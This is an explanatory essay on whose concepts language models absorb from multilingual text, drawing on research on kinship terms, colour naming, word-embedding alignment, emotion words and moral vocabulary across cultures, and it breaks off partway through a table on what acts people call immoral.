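# Which human ontology language models inherit from multilingual and multicultural text

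## What it means for a language model to inherit a human ontology

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing. Far more of that writing is in English than in any other language, but people all over the world contributed to it, and they do not all sort things into the same categories. An ontology is the set of categories that a person or community uses, together with the relations among them. Asking which ontology a model inherits means asking whose categories it uses when it interprets a request or acts on someone's behalf.

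Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that can send flood warnings to "keep my family safe". The people it should warn depend on what he means by "family". In *Daily Survey* (2022), 86% of 1,000 adult US citizens counted children as immediate family, and 33% counted aunts and uncles. *Traditional Patterns of Social Relations*, a Country Studies text from the US Library of Congress, says the traditional family among the Akan of Ghana includes a man's mother, her brothers and sisters, his own brothers, and his sisters and their children. His own children belong to their mother's family. Translators often render the Māori word *whānau* as "family", but Te Ara, the encyclopedia of New Zealand, describes a group that can extend to great-grandparents, cousins and foster children, and that includes relatives who have died. An assistant that always uses the same list of relatives for "family" will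 warn the wrong people for some users.

### Ontology, knowledge and values

The Akan father may well love his children more than his nephews. *Abusua*, the Akan word for this family traced through the mother, defines who belongs to the family but not how much he cares about anyone outside it. *Akan concepts and proverbs on abusua, 'family'* (Agyekum, 2024) also describes a modern nuclear family of father, mother and children that exists alongside the clan. So an assistant could make the opposite mistake by reading *abusua* into his English sentence and leaving his children without a warning.

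Ontology differs from both knowledge and values. Ontology determines whether a cousin is family, knowledge includes facts such as whether the cousin lives on the flood plain, and values determine how much the cousin's safety matters relative to other things. *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures of trees to separate ontology from values. Haghighi and colleagues asked the model GPT-4o to draw a tree, then asked again with "I'm from Iran" in front of the request, and again in Persian. The trees were much alike, each an isolated trunk under a half-circle of branches with no visible roots. Haghighi and colleagues ask whether a tree stops at the ground or includes its roots and the fungi that connect it to other trees, which is a question about ontology, whereas a critic concerned with values would ask whether Iranian landscapes get their fair share of the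 pictures.

A person's values, beliefs and concepts are hard to tell apart from their behaviour. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, represents a value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome on meeting it. In his example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can holds tuna. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show how concepts can also cause confusion, using the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that everyone has the concept "bike lane" might conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

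Rane and colleagues turned the example into an inference problem. An observer sees a route $\zeta$ and should estimate both what the walker wants, $R$, and the walker's own picture of how the streets work, $\tilde{T}$:

$$P(R,\tilde{T}\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde{T})\,P(R,\tilde{T})$$

They tested this on simulated walkers in small mazes. Some walkers did not realise that they could pass through certain light-coloured squares, so they could not reach their preferred goal in two of the three mazes. A program that estimated only $R$ inferred, with high confidence, that these walkers preferred the other goal. A program that estimated $R$ and $\tilde{T}$ together identified the correct goal, and the judgments of 100 human participants were much closer to this second program's. The result supports the general point that an observer who ignores concepts will misread values. This case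 is easy, though, because the walker is missing a fact that the observer knows and would presumably accept the correction. Kinship is harder because an Akan speaker is not missing any such fact, and there is no authoritative classification of relatives to use in correcting anyone.

### The pointers problem

The best-known statement of how values depend on concepts is *The Pointers Problem* (2020), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. People value trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they sense, rather than patterns of light on the retina. Wentworth calls these inferred things latent variables, meaning quantities in a person's model of the world that the person never observes directly. People also care about the actual state of these things. Someone who wants a missing friend to be happy would not be satisfied by a convincing forged letter. Yet the variable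 "my friend's happiness" is defined inside the person's own model, and some variables in such models match nothing outside them. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

An AI meant to help someone therefore has to find out what, in the world or in its own model, corresponds to the variables in that person's model, which is called the pointers problem. Adopting the person's model would mean adopting its mistakes, but the AI's own model may not contain the thing the person cares about. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) had earlier formalized a version of this problem for an artificial agent that replaces one model of the world with another. Let $U$ assign a number to every state in the old ontology $O_0$, and let $\phi$ match each state in the new ontology $O_1$ with a state in $O_0$. Then $U\circ\phi$ assigns numbers to the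 states of the new ontology. If $O_0$ has two states and $O_1$ has only one, $U\circ\phi$ can give that one state only a single number, whatever $\phi$ is. Similarly, a language model with no finer category than "uncle" has lost the distinction it needs to help an Akan speaker whose *abusua* includes his mother's brother but not his father's.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, doubts that a good translation always exists. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) imagines people who want to eliminate depression and think of it as one thing, while their AI represents only a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another. The AI could fail them by persuading them that depression is cured. Demski also expands the ghost example, imagining that nearly everyone you know tries to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy and explains honesty and diligence in terms of those ghosts.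 If the ghosts turned out not to exist, you might keep the honesty, drop it, or try to work out which of your values the belief had distorted. Demski argues that you would want help thinking this through and would not want anyone to treat your first reaction as your true values.

Wentworth and Demski write mostly about "the human" and the AI, but their argument requires only that a value refer to concepts in somebody's model, and people's models differ. If communities use different concepts, an AI that has learned "the human ontology" has learned either one community's ontology or some combination of several, and the phrase leaves unclear which. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) give an example of how differing concepts can cause disagreement between people. A young child thinks that a tall thin glass holds more juice than a short wide one, even after watching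 someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult may then fail to agree on a fair share of the juice, although both want fairness. The same paper holds that humans already share much of how they conceive of the world. How much they share, and what a model does where people's concepts differ, are empirical questions.

### The parts of a language model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or parts of words, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explain. The output is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, an estimate of what comes next. In between, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list that a model holds for a token at a given layer is a hidden state. (Researchers also speak of the residual stream or of intermediate representations, as in *A Primer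 on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).) Each layer adds two things to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{FFN}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The first added term comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens in the text. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token's list separately. After the last layer the model converts the final hidden state into the probabilities. Because of attention, the hidden state for "family" can differ between a sentence about an Akan funeral and a sentence about a tax return.

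Training sets a model's numerical parameters in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, in many languages if the developers want a multilingual model. Developers then usually fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of multilingual models, describes preference training, in which people rank alternative outputs or choose between them. Developers use those judgments to train a second model, which scores the first model's answers to guide its training. In some versions, other models rate the outputs instead of people.

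Pretraining and preference training shape a model's concepts differently. In pretraining, a category like *whānau* can help a model predict Māori writing, while a narrower category of family can help the same model predict an American insurance form. Preference training rewards the answers that raters like, along with whatever idea of family those answers assume. Raters can only choose among the options they are shown, as Haghighi and colleagues also point out.

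"Inherit" can mean that a model carries a distinction in its hidden states or that it acts on that distinction in its answers. The first does not guarantee the second, and fluent use of a word is weak evidence of either. Rane and colleagues recall W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and everything the linguist observes fits both. Similarly, a model that uses *whānau* correctly in a hundred sentences may still treat it as little more than a Māori word for the English concept "family".

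### Language, country, culture and community

Studies of language models often use one kind of group as a proxy for another. For example, they might treat a prompt in Japanese as representing Japanese culture, or the average answer in a national survey as representing everyone in the country. A language is a shared vocabulary and grammar, a country is a political unit, and a culture is a body of practices and ideas that people hand down. A community here means a group that shares concepts and norms, and it may be smaller or larger than a country or the group of people who speak a language.

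In Ghana, people who share a language or a nationality don't always share a culture. "Akan" names both a people and a language. Agyekum reports that 47.5% of Ghana's population was Akan in the 2021 census, and that about 44% of the non-Akans use the language as a lingua franca. Some groups, such as the Nzema, share cultural traits with the Akan but have their own first languages. Some speakers of Bono, an Akan dialect, live across the border in Côte d'Ivoire. The Ewe, who also live in Ghana, trace descent through the father. A prompt in Akan could come from any of these people, and "a person from Ghana" could be Akan or Ewe, although the two groups trace descent differently.

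People in the same country don't necessarily share a concept of family either. Te Ara describes clashes in marriages between Māori and Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent), where one partner sees the family's independence as important and the other sees the support of the *whānau* as crucial. In the *Daily Survey* poll, 58% of Americans called aunts and uncles extended family, while a third called them immediate family. Even one person's usage can vary. The same Māori speaker may list parents, grandparents, brothers and sisters on one occasion and everyone they are related to on another, depending on who is asking and why.

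Experiments can vary these things one at a time. The tree prompts did this on a small scale by naming Iran in English and then switching to Persian without naming Iran. Language alone can change an answer. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto and colleagues, 2025) reports that individual models gave conflicting judgments in English and Japanese about what it takes to know how to do something.

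### Four candidate answers

A model may inherit the ontology of English speakers, who wrote most of its training text. "Family" would then mean, by default, the parents and children of one household, even when the user writes in Akan. LibreTexts' *Defining Family and Household* describes this definition as the common view in many Western societies. The American poll shows that English speakers do not fully agree among themselves.

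Alternatively, the model might average everything it has read and form a category that no community uses, such as a family category that includes parents, children and only some uncles. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, warn of "probabilistic flattening". Their example is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which acknowledges someone's hard work and has four different social uses. A system that always translates it as "good job" loses the differences between those uses, but can still score perfectly if the reference translation loses them too. They represent a concept as a cloud of points, one for each use in context, and argue that a translation can match the centre of the cloud and still scramble the arrangement of its points. They concede that their evidence does not settle whether more training data would solve the problem.

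The more hopeful possibility is that the model would keep a mixture of ontologies and select among them by context, much as the Māori speaker does when deciding how widely to answer. Its choice would then depend on how much context the user provides, and a five-word message about his family provides very little.

The last candidate is a core common to all languages. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the observation that human groups on different continents, with no coordination, form concepts that match the same regularities in the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when such agreement must happen. Take two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and suppose that each agent's concept accounts for everything linking the two parts. One agent can then guarantee that their concept $\Lambda$ translates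 into the other's terms exactly when $\Lambda$ can also be read off from either part alone:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The temperature of a gas meets the condition, at least approximately, because you can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas. Family is a less promising case. In a modern Akan household, living arrangements may indicate a family of parents and children, while inheritance indicates the *abusua*, so the two don't identify a single grouping. It is also unclear from the data so far how large the core is. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) reports that large-scale comparisons of text across languages have given markedly mixed results, and that it is unclear whether the inconsistency lies in people's concepts or only in their words.

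More than one of these answers can be true of the same model. It could use a shared core of concepts for trees and temperature, hold a mixture of kinship concepts in its hidden states, and still answer from the majority's ontology whenever a prompt names no community. Haghighi and colleagues found a hint of this when they questioned four chatbots, all now several generations old. Even where the training data contained diverse ontologies, the answers showed relatively little of that diversity. They present the exercise as provisional. If the pattern is general, adding more text from a community would not by itself bring that community's concepts into the model's answers.

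## How everyday categories and word meanings differ between languages

Languages differ in how many basic colour words they have, even though most people see much the same range of colours, which makes colour a natural place to look for an ontology that all human communities share. A language's basic colour words are roughly the smallest set of simple words that its speakers can use to name any colour. English has eleven, while most of the unwritten languages surveyed have between two and six, according to *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*.

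### Colour

In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared colour words in 20 languages. They concluded that all the languages draw on the same eleven categories and add words for them in a partly fixed order. Anthropologists objected that every speaker in the study also knew English, that the interviews took place around San Francisco, and that the study sometimes relied on a single speaker for a whole language.

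The World Color Survey, which began in 1976, was a much larger test of the same claims. *World Color Survey* (Kay and Cook, 2015) describes the procedure. Missionary linguists interviewed about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages, in the places where the speakers lived. They used 330 colour chips, of which 320 covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness and the other ten ran from white through grey to black. They showed each person the chips one at a time, in the same scrambled order, and asked them to name the colour of each. Then they showed the whole set as a chart and asked the speaker to point to the best example of every colour word.

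The naming systems differed a great deal. In the smallest type, one word covers white, red and yellow, and another covers black, green and blue. Other languages have a single word for green and blue, a category researchers call "grue". But the categories are far from random. Kay and Terry Regier located the centre of each named category and measured how closely the centres from different languages clustered. They then rotated each language's naming pattern around the hue circle by a random amount. In 1,000 trials, the rotated centres never clustered as tightly as the real ones. The colours that speakers choose as the best examples of their colour words cluster even more tightly. Regier, Kay and Cook found that these clusters lie near the colours English speakers pick as the best white, black, red, green, yellow and blue.

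Majid reports in *Comparing Lexicons Cross-Linguistically* that when speakers of grue languages, which have one word for green and blue, choose the best example of that word, around a third pick a colour midway between the two. This counts against the idea that human vision privileges these six colours and each language only groups them differently, because speakers should then pick the best green or the best blue. Abbott, Griffiths and Regier (2016) add in *Focal colors across languages are representative members of color categories* that every one of the 330 chips was somebody's best example of a colour word.

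Abbott and colleagues turn the explanation around. They propose that the category comes first, and that its best example is the chip that most clearly belongs to it and to no other. They score a chip $x$ as an example of a colour word $t$ by

$$R(x,t)=\log\frac{p(x\mid t)}{\sum_{t'\neq t}p(x\mid t')\,p(t')}$$

The numerator is high when $x$ lies near the middle of the chips that the speaker calls $t$. The denominator is high when $x$ would also be a likely chip for the speaker's other words, with more weight on words that cover more chips. Abbott and colleagues used each speaker's naming to predict that speaker's best examples, and this score was more accurate than four simpler ones, including similarity to the centre of the category and similarity to its most vivid chip. If they are right, best examples are similar across languages because the categories are, and they shift where the categories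 differ. The midway choices of grue speakers fit this account well.

All of these results come from people's responses to a colour chart, which can miss part of what a word means. Critics of the survey point out that many apparent colour words in small-scale languages also carry information about texture or succulence. The painted chips don't vary in either, so such a word would look like an ordinary colour term. In *Semantic typology*, Moore, Donelson and colleagues (2015) therefore warn researchers not to confuse a word's meaning with the way speakers apply it to a set of test materials.

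The survey also used each hue at its strongest available saturation, which probably makes naming look more consistent than it is in daily life. Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, asked 92 people at a university in Kazakhstan to name 18 shades of red, yellow and green in any language they liked. Answers matched the intended hue 74% of the time for strongly saturated shades but only 25% of the time for weakly saturated ones. Most people answered in Russian and the analysis pools the languages, so the drop reflects how people name muted colours, not a difference between Kazakh and Russian.

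### Words for relatives

A few attributes can describe most relatives: their gender, their relative age, and the chain of parents, children and siblings that connects them to the speaker. Languages combine these attributes differently, which creates lexical gaps, concepts that one language names with a single word and another does not. The table's words for brothers and sisters come from *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (Khalilia, Bella and colleagues, 2023). A dash marks a gap.

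| Meaning | English | Japanese | Indonesian | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brother | brother | – | – | – |
| sister | sister | – | – | – |
| elder sibling | – | – | kakak | – |
| younger sibling | – | – | adik | adhi |
| elder brother | – | ani | abang | kangmas |
| elder sister | – | ane | – | mbakyu |
| younger brother | – | otōto | – | – |
| younger sister | – | imōto | – | – |

No meaning in the table has a word in all four languages. Anyone translating "my sister" into Javanese has to know whether she is older or younger than the speaker. Khalilia and colleagues used Google Translate to translate "my sister is ten years older than me" into Javanese, and the result meant "my younger sibling is ten years older than me".

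*Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) presents a database of such gaps, covering 198 kinship concepts in 699 languages, with 1,911 words and 37,370 gaps. Northern Sami, for example, has *eahki* for a father's elder brother, *čeahci* for a father's younger brother and *eanu* for a mother's brother, all of whom English speakers call "uncle". These words separate the mother's brother, who belongs to an Akan speaker's *abusua*, from the father's brothers, who do not. In English, the speaker would have to spell out the difference.

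The total depends partly on the list of relatives, since a more finely divided list would produce more gaps. It also depends on what counts as a word. Khishigsuren and colleagues record a gap when speakers can express a concept only by combining words freely, as in "father's elder brother". They accept fixed phrases such as "little brother", which would fill one of the English gaps in the table above. They inferred most of the gaps by rule from an anthropologist's catalogue of kinship patterns and the online dictionary Wiktionary. Speakers of ten languages then helped check the gaps inferred from Wiktionary, and at least 99% were correct.

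Vocabulary also differs between dialects that outsiders treat as one language. Algerian Arabic has a word for a younger brother, *maazoozi*, with no equivalent in Gulf Arabic. Khalilia and colleagues collected 223 kinship terms and 1,619 gaps, or kinship concepts without a word, from seven Arabic dialects and three languages of Indonesia. A dataset labelled "Arabic" can therefore mix several systems of kinship terms.

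### Comparing whole vocabularies

Colour and kinship are small domains, and researchers may have chosen them because they vary in interesting ways. Large collections of text allow a broader comparison. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages using word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program computes from text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. An embedding of this kind is the same wherever the word occurs, unlike a hidden state.

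Take English "beautiful" and French *beau*. The procedure starts with the 100 words whose embeddings lie closest to "beautiful", counting only words with a French translation in the dataset. "Colourful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "beautiful", "love" 0.53 and "delicate" 0.51. The next step is to translate these neighbours and measure how close each translation lies to *beau*. *Multicolore* scores 0.22, *aimer* 0.32 and *fin* 0.20. The correlation between the English similarities and the French ones is the English-to-French score, $r_{i\to j}$. Thompson and colleagues then start again from the neighbours of *beau* and work back into English. The alignment of the concept $c$ is the average of the two:

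$$a(c)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[r_{i\to j}(c)+r_{j\to i}(c)\right]$$

"Tuesday" and Danish *tirsdag* align well because both have the other days of the week as near neighbours. But "beautiful" and French *beau* align poorly. The nearest neighbours of *beau* include the French words for brother, father, son and uncle, presumably because *beau* is used in words for in-laws, such as *beau-frère* (brother-in-law). So a low score can result from a word's use in compounds, and doesn't necessarily mean that French speakers have an unusual idea of beauty.

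The measure agrees moderately with human judgments. Its scores correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar Dutch and English translations are in meaning, and at 0.29 for Japanese and English. When Thompson and colleagues averaged the Dutch scores by domain, the correlation rose to 0.60, so the measure is a better guide to domains than to single words.

Two embeddings of English computed from different collections of text align at only 0.53 on average, which is a more sensible ceiling than 1 for comparisons between languages. Across languages, words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives aligned best, and the highest-scoring of them reached between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "water" 0.28, "move" 0.14, and "feather" and "branch" 0.12. Household items, basic actions and motion ranked last among the 21 domains. Thompson and colleagues found no significant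 relation between how concrete a word is and how well it aligns, although concrete words should align best if words simply labelled things that everyone perceives.

Thompson and colleagues compared alignment with 92 non-linguistic traits of the societies that speak the languages, such as how people get their food. Languages of more similar societies had better-aligned words, even after adjusting for geographic distance and shared ancestry. Noise in the embeddings could also lower alignment scores, but it would not produce this pattern. Culture, history and geography together accounted for about 36% of the variation between languages. The link with culture was strongest for words about food and drink, time, animals and the body. It was weak for motion, basic actions and emotion, though other methods capture differences in emotion words more fully. Many of the cultural records had missing entries,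 which the researchers filled in with a method that recovered known values 74% of the time. The word lists also come from a dictionary project on northern Eurasia, and the study could include only languages with a sizeable Wikipedia, which rules out the unwritten languages of the World Color Survey.

### Why kinship words align

The high scores for kinship are surprising given the 37,370 lexical gaps. Thompson and colleagues attribute these scores to the few dimensions that organise close relatives. Gender and generation determine how "mother", "son" and "grandmother" relate to one another, much as counting in tens determines how "five" relates to "ten".

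Their method probably contributes as well. They chose concepts that translate well, and a concept counts for a pair of languages only if the data have a word for it in both. On average, 797 of the 1,010 concepts met that condition. English has no word for "father's elder brother", so that concept cannot lower the score of any pair that includes English, and the kinship words that remain are ones where the two vocabularies already overlap.

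A kinship word can align well with its translation even if the two words cover different people. Suppose a language has one word for both a father and a father's brother. Its speakers will still use that word alongside their words for "mother", "son" and "daughter", so it may align closely with English "father" even though it can refer to several men. Alignment measures the contexts of a word, whereas the kinship database records which distinctions a vocabulary makes, so both results can be true. Contexts also vary with culture. Kinship words aligned better between societies with similar settlements and community organisation, with a correlation of 0.28.

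### Similar within domains, different between them

Thompson and colleagues looked only at each word's nearest neighbours. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, compared distances across the entire vocabulary. They used Wikipedia in 35 languages and 38,500 essays that native speakers of those languages had written for a language test while learning English. The essays were all in English, so they needed no translation, and the 28 essay questions kept the topics roughly constant.

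Lewis and colleagues sorted words into clusters by meaning, with "earth" and "sun" in one cluster and "sacred" and "deity" in another. For every pair of languages, they then measured how well the distances between words in one language predict the distances in the other. Distances within a cluster matched better than distances between clusters, with a correlation that was higher by 0.058 on average in the essays and by 0.038 in Wikipedia. The difference was modest, but in the essays it was very consistent across language pairs. Speakers of different languages thus agree fairly well on which words belong with "sun", but less well on how close astronomy is to religion.

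Essays by native speakers of the same language were also more alike than essays by speakers of different languages, and the effect was stronger in essays with low marks. Grammatical errors did not explain it. Lewis and colleagues describe "semantic accents", habits of association that people bring into English from their first language. But people with the same first language often also share schools and news, and giving everyone the same essay question does not remove those influences. If semantic accents are real, English text itself mixes associations from different languages, because many of its writers first spoke another language.

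The two studies disagree on concreteness. Lewis and colleagues divided their words into ten groups from most abstract to most concrete and found that the more concrete groups matched better across languages, with correlations of 0.78 in the essays and 0.82 in Wikipedia. They attribute the disagreement to sampling, since they drew about 10,000 words at random and compared all of them with one another, while Thompson and colleagues used a chosen list and 100 neighbours per word. This explanation is plausible. However, a correlation across ten group averages hides the differences between individual words, so 0.82 does not mean that concreteness predicts much about any particular word. Lewis and colleagues themselves say that it predicts only part of the variation. They also found that geographic distance predicted differences in the use of words as concrete as "water" and "sun".

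### Shared perception and useful categories

Universalists have good evidence on their side. The colour centres and the best examples both cluster among people who had no written language in common. To explain this, Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed that a colour word is most informative when the colours it covers look alike, because a listener can then guess the intended shade closely. They computed the best ways to divide the chips on this principle, given a fixed number of words, and the results resembled many real systems. However, *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* reports that the model works for up to six categories, but that languages with eleven do not divide colours as it predicts.

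Efficient colour categories can emerge without anyone designing them. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, simulated agents developed nearly optimal colour categories through simple trial and error. In laboratory experiments, people learned invented colour words from a few examples and extended them to new colours. Repeated learning of this sort made the invented systems more like those recorded in the World Color Survey. However, the participants already knew English colour words, which may still have influenced them even though they were told to treat the language as new.

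Kemp and Regier (2012) similarly argued that kinship categories balance simplicity against informativeness. The sibling words in the table illustrate this balance. Japanese has four words, which always specify both the sibling's gender and who is older. Javanese has three, because its word for a younger sibling doesn't specify gender. English has two, which specify gender but not relative age. More words let speakers be more specific, but there is more to learn. By contrast, a language with one word for elder brothers and younger sisters, and another for all other siblings, would be hard to learn and not very informative.

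This kind of account explains why so few of the possible systems occur, but it does not single out one of them. Japanese, Javanese and English speakers have all settled on reasonable trade-offs, and Abbott and colleagues likewise accept that languages can divide colour in different informative ways. A shared pressure towards useful categories is therefore compatible with several ontologies, and an AI that searched for the most efficient human category system would find more than one.

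Another universalist argument rests on colexification, the use of one word for two concepts, as when Hungarian *hét* means both "seven" and "week". Hyejin Youn and colleagues compared colexification of a set of basic concepts such as water and sun and found that neighbouring or culturally similar languages were no more alike than languages picked at random. Thompson and colleagues applied a similar measure to their own data and also found no significant link with culture. But their measure based on contexts explained 6.5 times as much of the variation in people's Dutch–English ratings. Colexification may reflect how words acquire new senses over centuries, and people may hardly use some of the listed senses today.

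### From different words to different concepts

Differences in vocabulary do not by themselves show that people have different concepts. Jahai, a language of the Malay Peninsula, has no general word for the head, the face, the arm or the leg, but it has words for the upper arm, the lower arm, the hand and the spectacle-shaped area around the eyes. In a sample of about 600 languages, more than a third had no separate words for hand and arm. Majid, who reports both findings, warns against equating a word's meaning with a concept. English has no everyday word for the back of the knee, but English speakers can easily find it.

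Grammar and habit also affect what people mention. To say that a bee flew into a house, a speaker of Yucatec Maya would ordinarily use a verb closer to "become inside". Moore and colleagues point out that the same verb would work if someone placed a toy house over a motionless bee. Yucatec speakers can add that the bee flew, but they would normally do so only to emphasize it, so leaving it out doesn't imply that they didn't notice.

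Sorting tasks offer a more direct test, because people can group things without naming them. English speakers distinguish a chair from a sofa by how many people it seats, while Chinese speakers use *yizi* for hard, unupholstered seats. Malt and colleagues (1999), in *Knowing versus Naming*, studied such differences with bottles, jars and other containers. Speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese grouped the containers quite differently by name, but agreed much more closely on which ones were similar. So people's vocabularies for ordinary objects can differ much more than the way they see those objects.

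Words sometimes affect how different people judge two colours to be. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* reviews a comparison of speakers of English and Tarahumara, a language of Mexico, in which people whose language has separate words for two colours exaggerated the difference between them. The review links such effects to naming the colours during the task. Someone who silently labels one chip "green" and another "blue" has an extra reason to call them different, even if they might see the chips just as a Tarahumara speaker does.

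People can also share words despite having different experiences. Shepard and Cooper (1992), whose work Majid describes, asked people with red-green colour blindness to sort colour chips and then colour names. They placed red and green chips close together, as their eyesight would suggest, but arranged the names much as people with normal colour vision do. They must have learned that arrangement largely from how others talk. A language model trained only on text could learn it too, so the arrangement would be weak evidence that the model had the same concept as a sighted person.

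Speakers of one language do not all divide colours alike either. Lindsey and Brown (2009), in *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity*, sorted the naming systems of 2,367 speakers and found that they fell into between three and six types. The same types appeared in unrelated languages around the world. Kay and Cook add that there were few languages in which all the speakers followed the same type. Best examples of colours also varied far more between speakers of one language than between the averages of different languages. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, found that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, had no name for many colours and agreed little about most of the rest. The familiar categories appeared, in an early form, only in the pattern across many individuals.

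A single person can also switch between systems. In *Color naming in Tsimane'–Spanish bilinguals*, people who spoke Spanish and Tsimane', a language of Bolivia, chose similar colour chips in the two languages for five of seven colour words, but their choices differed for blue and brown. This is a small human example of a mixture of ontologies in which the language of the question determines which one is used.

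The variation extends beyond colour. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected people's ratings of how similar things are and which features they have. They estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings in the population. Participants tended to assume, wrongly, that others meant the same thing by a word as they did. A model that learns an English noun from millions of writers therefore combines many concepts, even without training on other languages.

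## How emotion and moral concepts differ between cultures

People state what they value in words like "love", "fair" and "immoral". If these words differ in meaning from their accepted translations, speakers of two languages can seem to endorse the same value and still want different things. Lewis and colleagues found that abstract words match less well across languages than concrete ones, which gives some reason to expect such differences. They are harder to test for than differences in colour naming, because researchers can show people a chart of colours but not one of emotions or moral wrongs.

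### Emotion words

*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) studies colexification, the use of one word for more than one concept. Persian speakers use *ænduh* for both grief and regret, while speakers of one dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, use *dard* for both grief and anxiety. Persian speakers may therefore think of grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers as closer to anxiety.

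The team collected such cases in a database of 2,474 languages and 2,439 concepts, 24 of them emotions. They then built a network of emotions for each of 20 language families. Two emotions are linked if they share a word, and the link is stronger if they share one in more languages. An algorithm divided each network into clusters of emotions that are more strongly linked to one another than to the rest.

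To compare two families, take every pair of emotions and check whether the families agree about it, either by putting both emotions in one cluster or by separating them. The proportion of pairs on which they agree is the Rand index, $RI$. Some agreement would occur by chance, so Jackson and colleagues used an adjusted version:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{RI-E[RI]}{1-E[RI]}$$

Here $E[RI]$ is the agreement expected by chance. The score is 1 for identical clusters and 0 for chance agreement. The average across all pairs of families was 0.09. Networks with few lines can lower the score artificially, so the team also averaged only the comparisons that showed more similarity than chance, which gave 0.22. Colour concepts scored 0.35 and 0.41 on the same two measures. Loose dictionary definitions would presumably affect colours as well, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

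In the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia, anxiety is close to fear, but in Austroasiatic languages it is closer to grief and regret. *Do Words for Emotions—Like “Happy” or “Fear”—Mean the Same Thing*, the researchers' own summary in Behavioral Scientist, reports that "love" is linked to "want" and "like" in Indo-European languages but to "pity" and "grief" in Austronesian ones.

Language families that are geographically closer have more similar clusters of emotion words, which Jackson and colleagues attribute to contact and shared ancestry. The correlation between distance and similarity was −0.26, so distance accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Still, Youn and colleagues found no such resemblance between neighbouring languages for concepts like water and sun, so contact may affect emotion words more.

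The networks also have a common structure. Two hundred online participants rated the emotions on six dimensions, and Jackson and colleagues used the ratings to predict which cluster each emotion belonged to. They then removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the predictions fitted. Removing pleasantness worsened the fit by 324 points on average, and removing activation, the degree of bodily arousal, worsened it by 209. Removing any of the other four (approach, certainty, dominance and sociality) worsened it by no more than 36. Pleasantness was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 families they could analyse this way, and activation was the best in the other six. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom share a cluster, although some Austronesian languages use one word for love and pity.

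The fact that Austronesian speakers use one word for love and pity does not show whether they feel love differently. English speakers call both jokes and strange noises "funny" without confusing humour with oddness. The researchers suggest measuring people's bodily reactions to find out whether the feelings differ.

### Which acts people call immoral

Researchers can ask people directly about moral concepts. In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) studied the English word "immoral" and its standard Chinese translation, *bu daode*. They first checked the translation with 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. They asked 16 of the students to translate "immoral", and 15 wrote *bu daode*. The other 31 all preferred *bu daode* to a word closer to "evil".

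About 600 university students in five cities completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". Stealing was the most common kind of answer in Vancouver and Melbourne, while littering and spitting were most common in Shanghai. Killing was among the ten most common answers in both Western cities, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it.

People might leave out killing simply because it doesn't come to mind, so in a second study 480 students all labelled the same 26 acts. They could call each act "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". The table gives the percentage who chose "immoral" for eight of the acts.

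| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 81 | 75 | 42 |
| Stealing | 83 | 72 | 56 |
| Cheating on a spouse | 83 | 92 | 79 |
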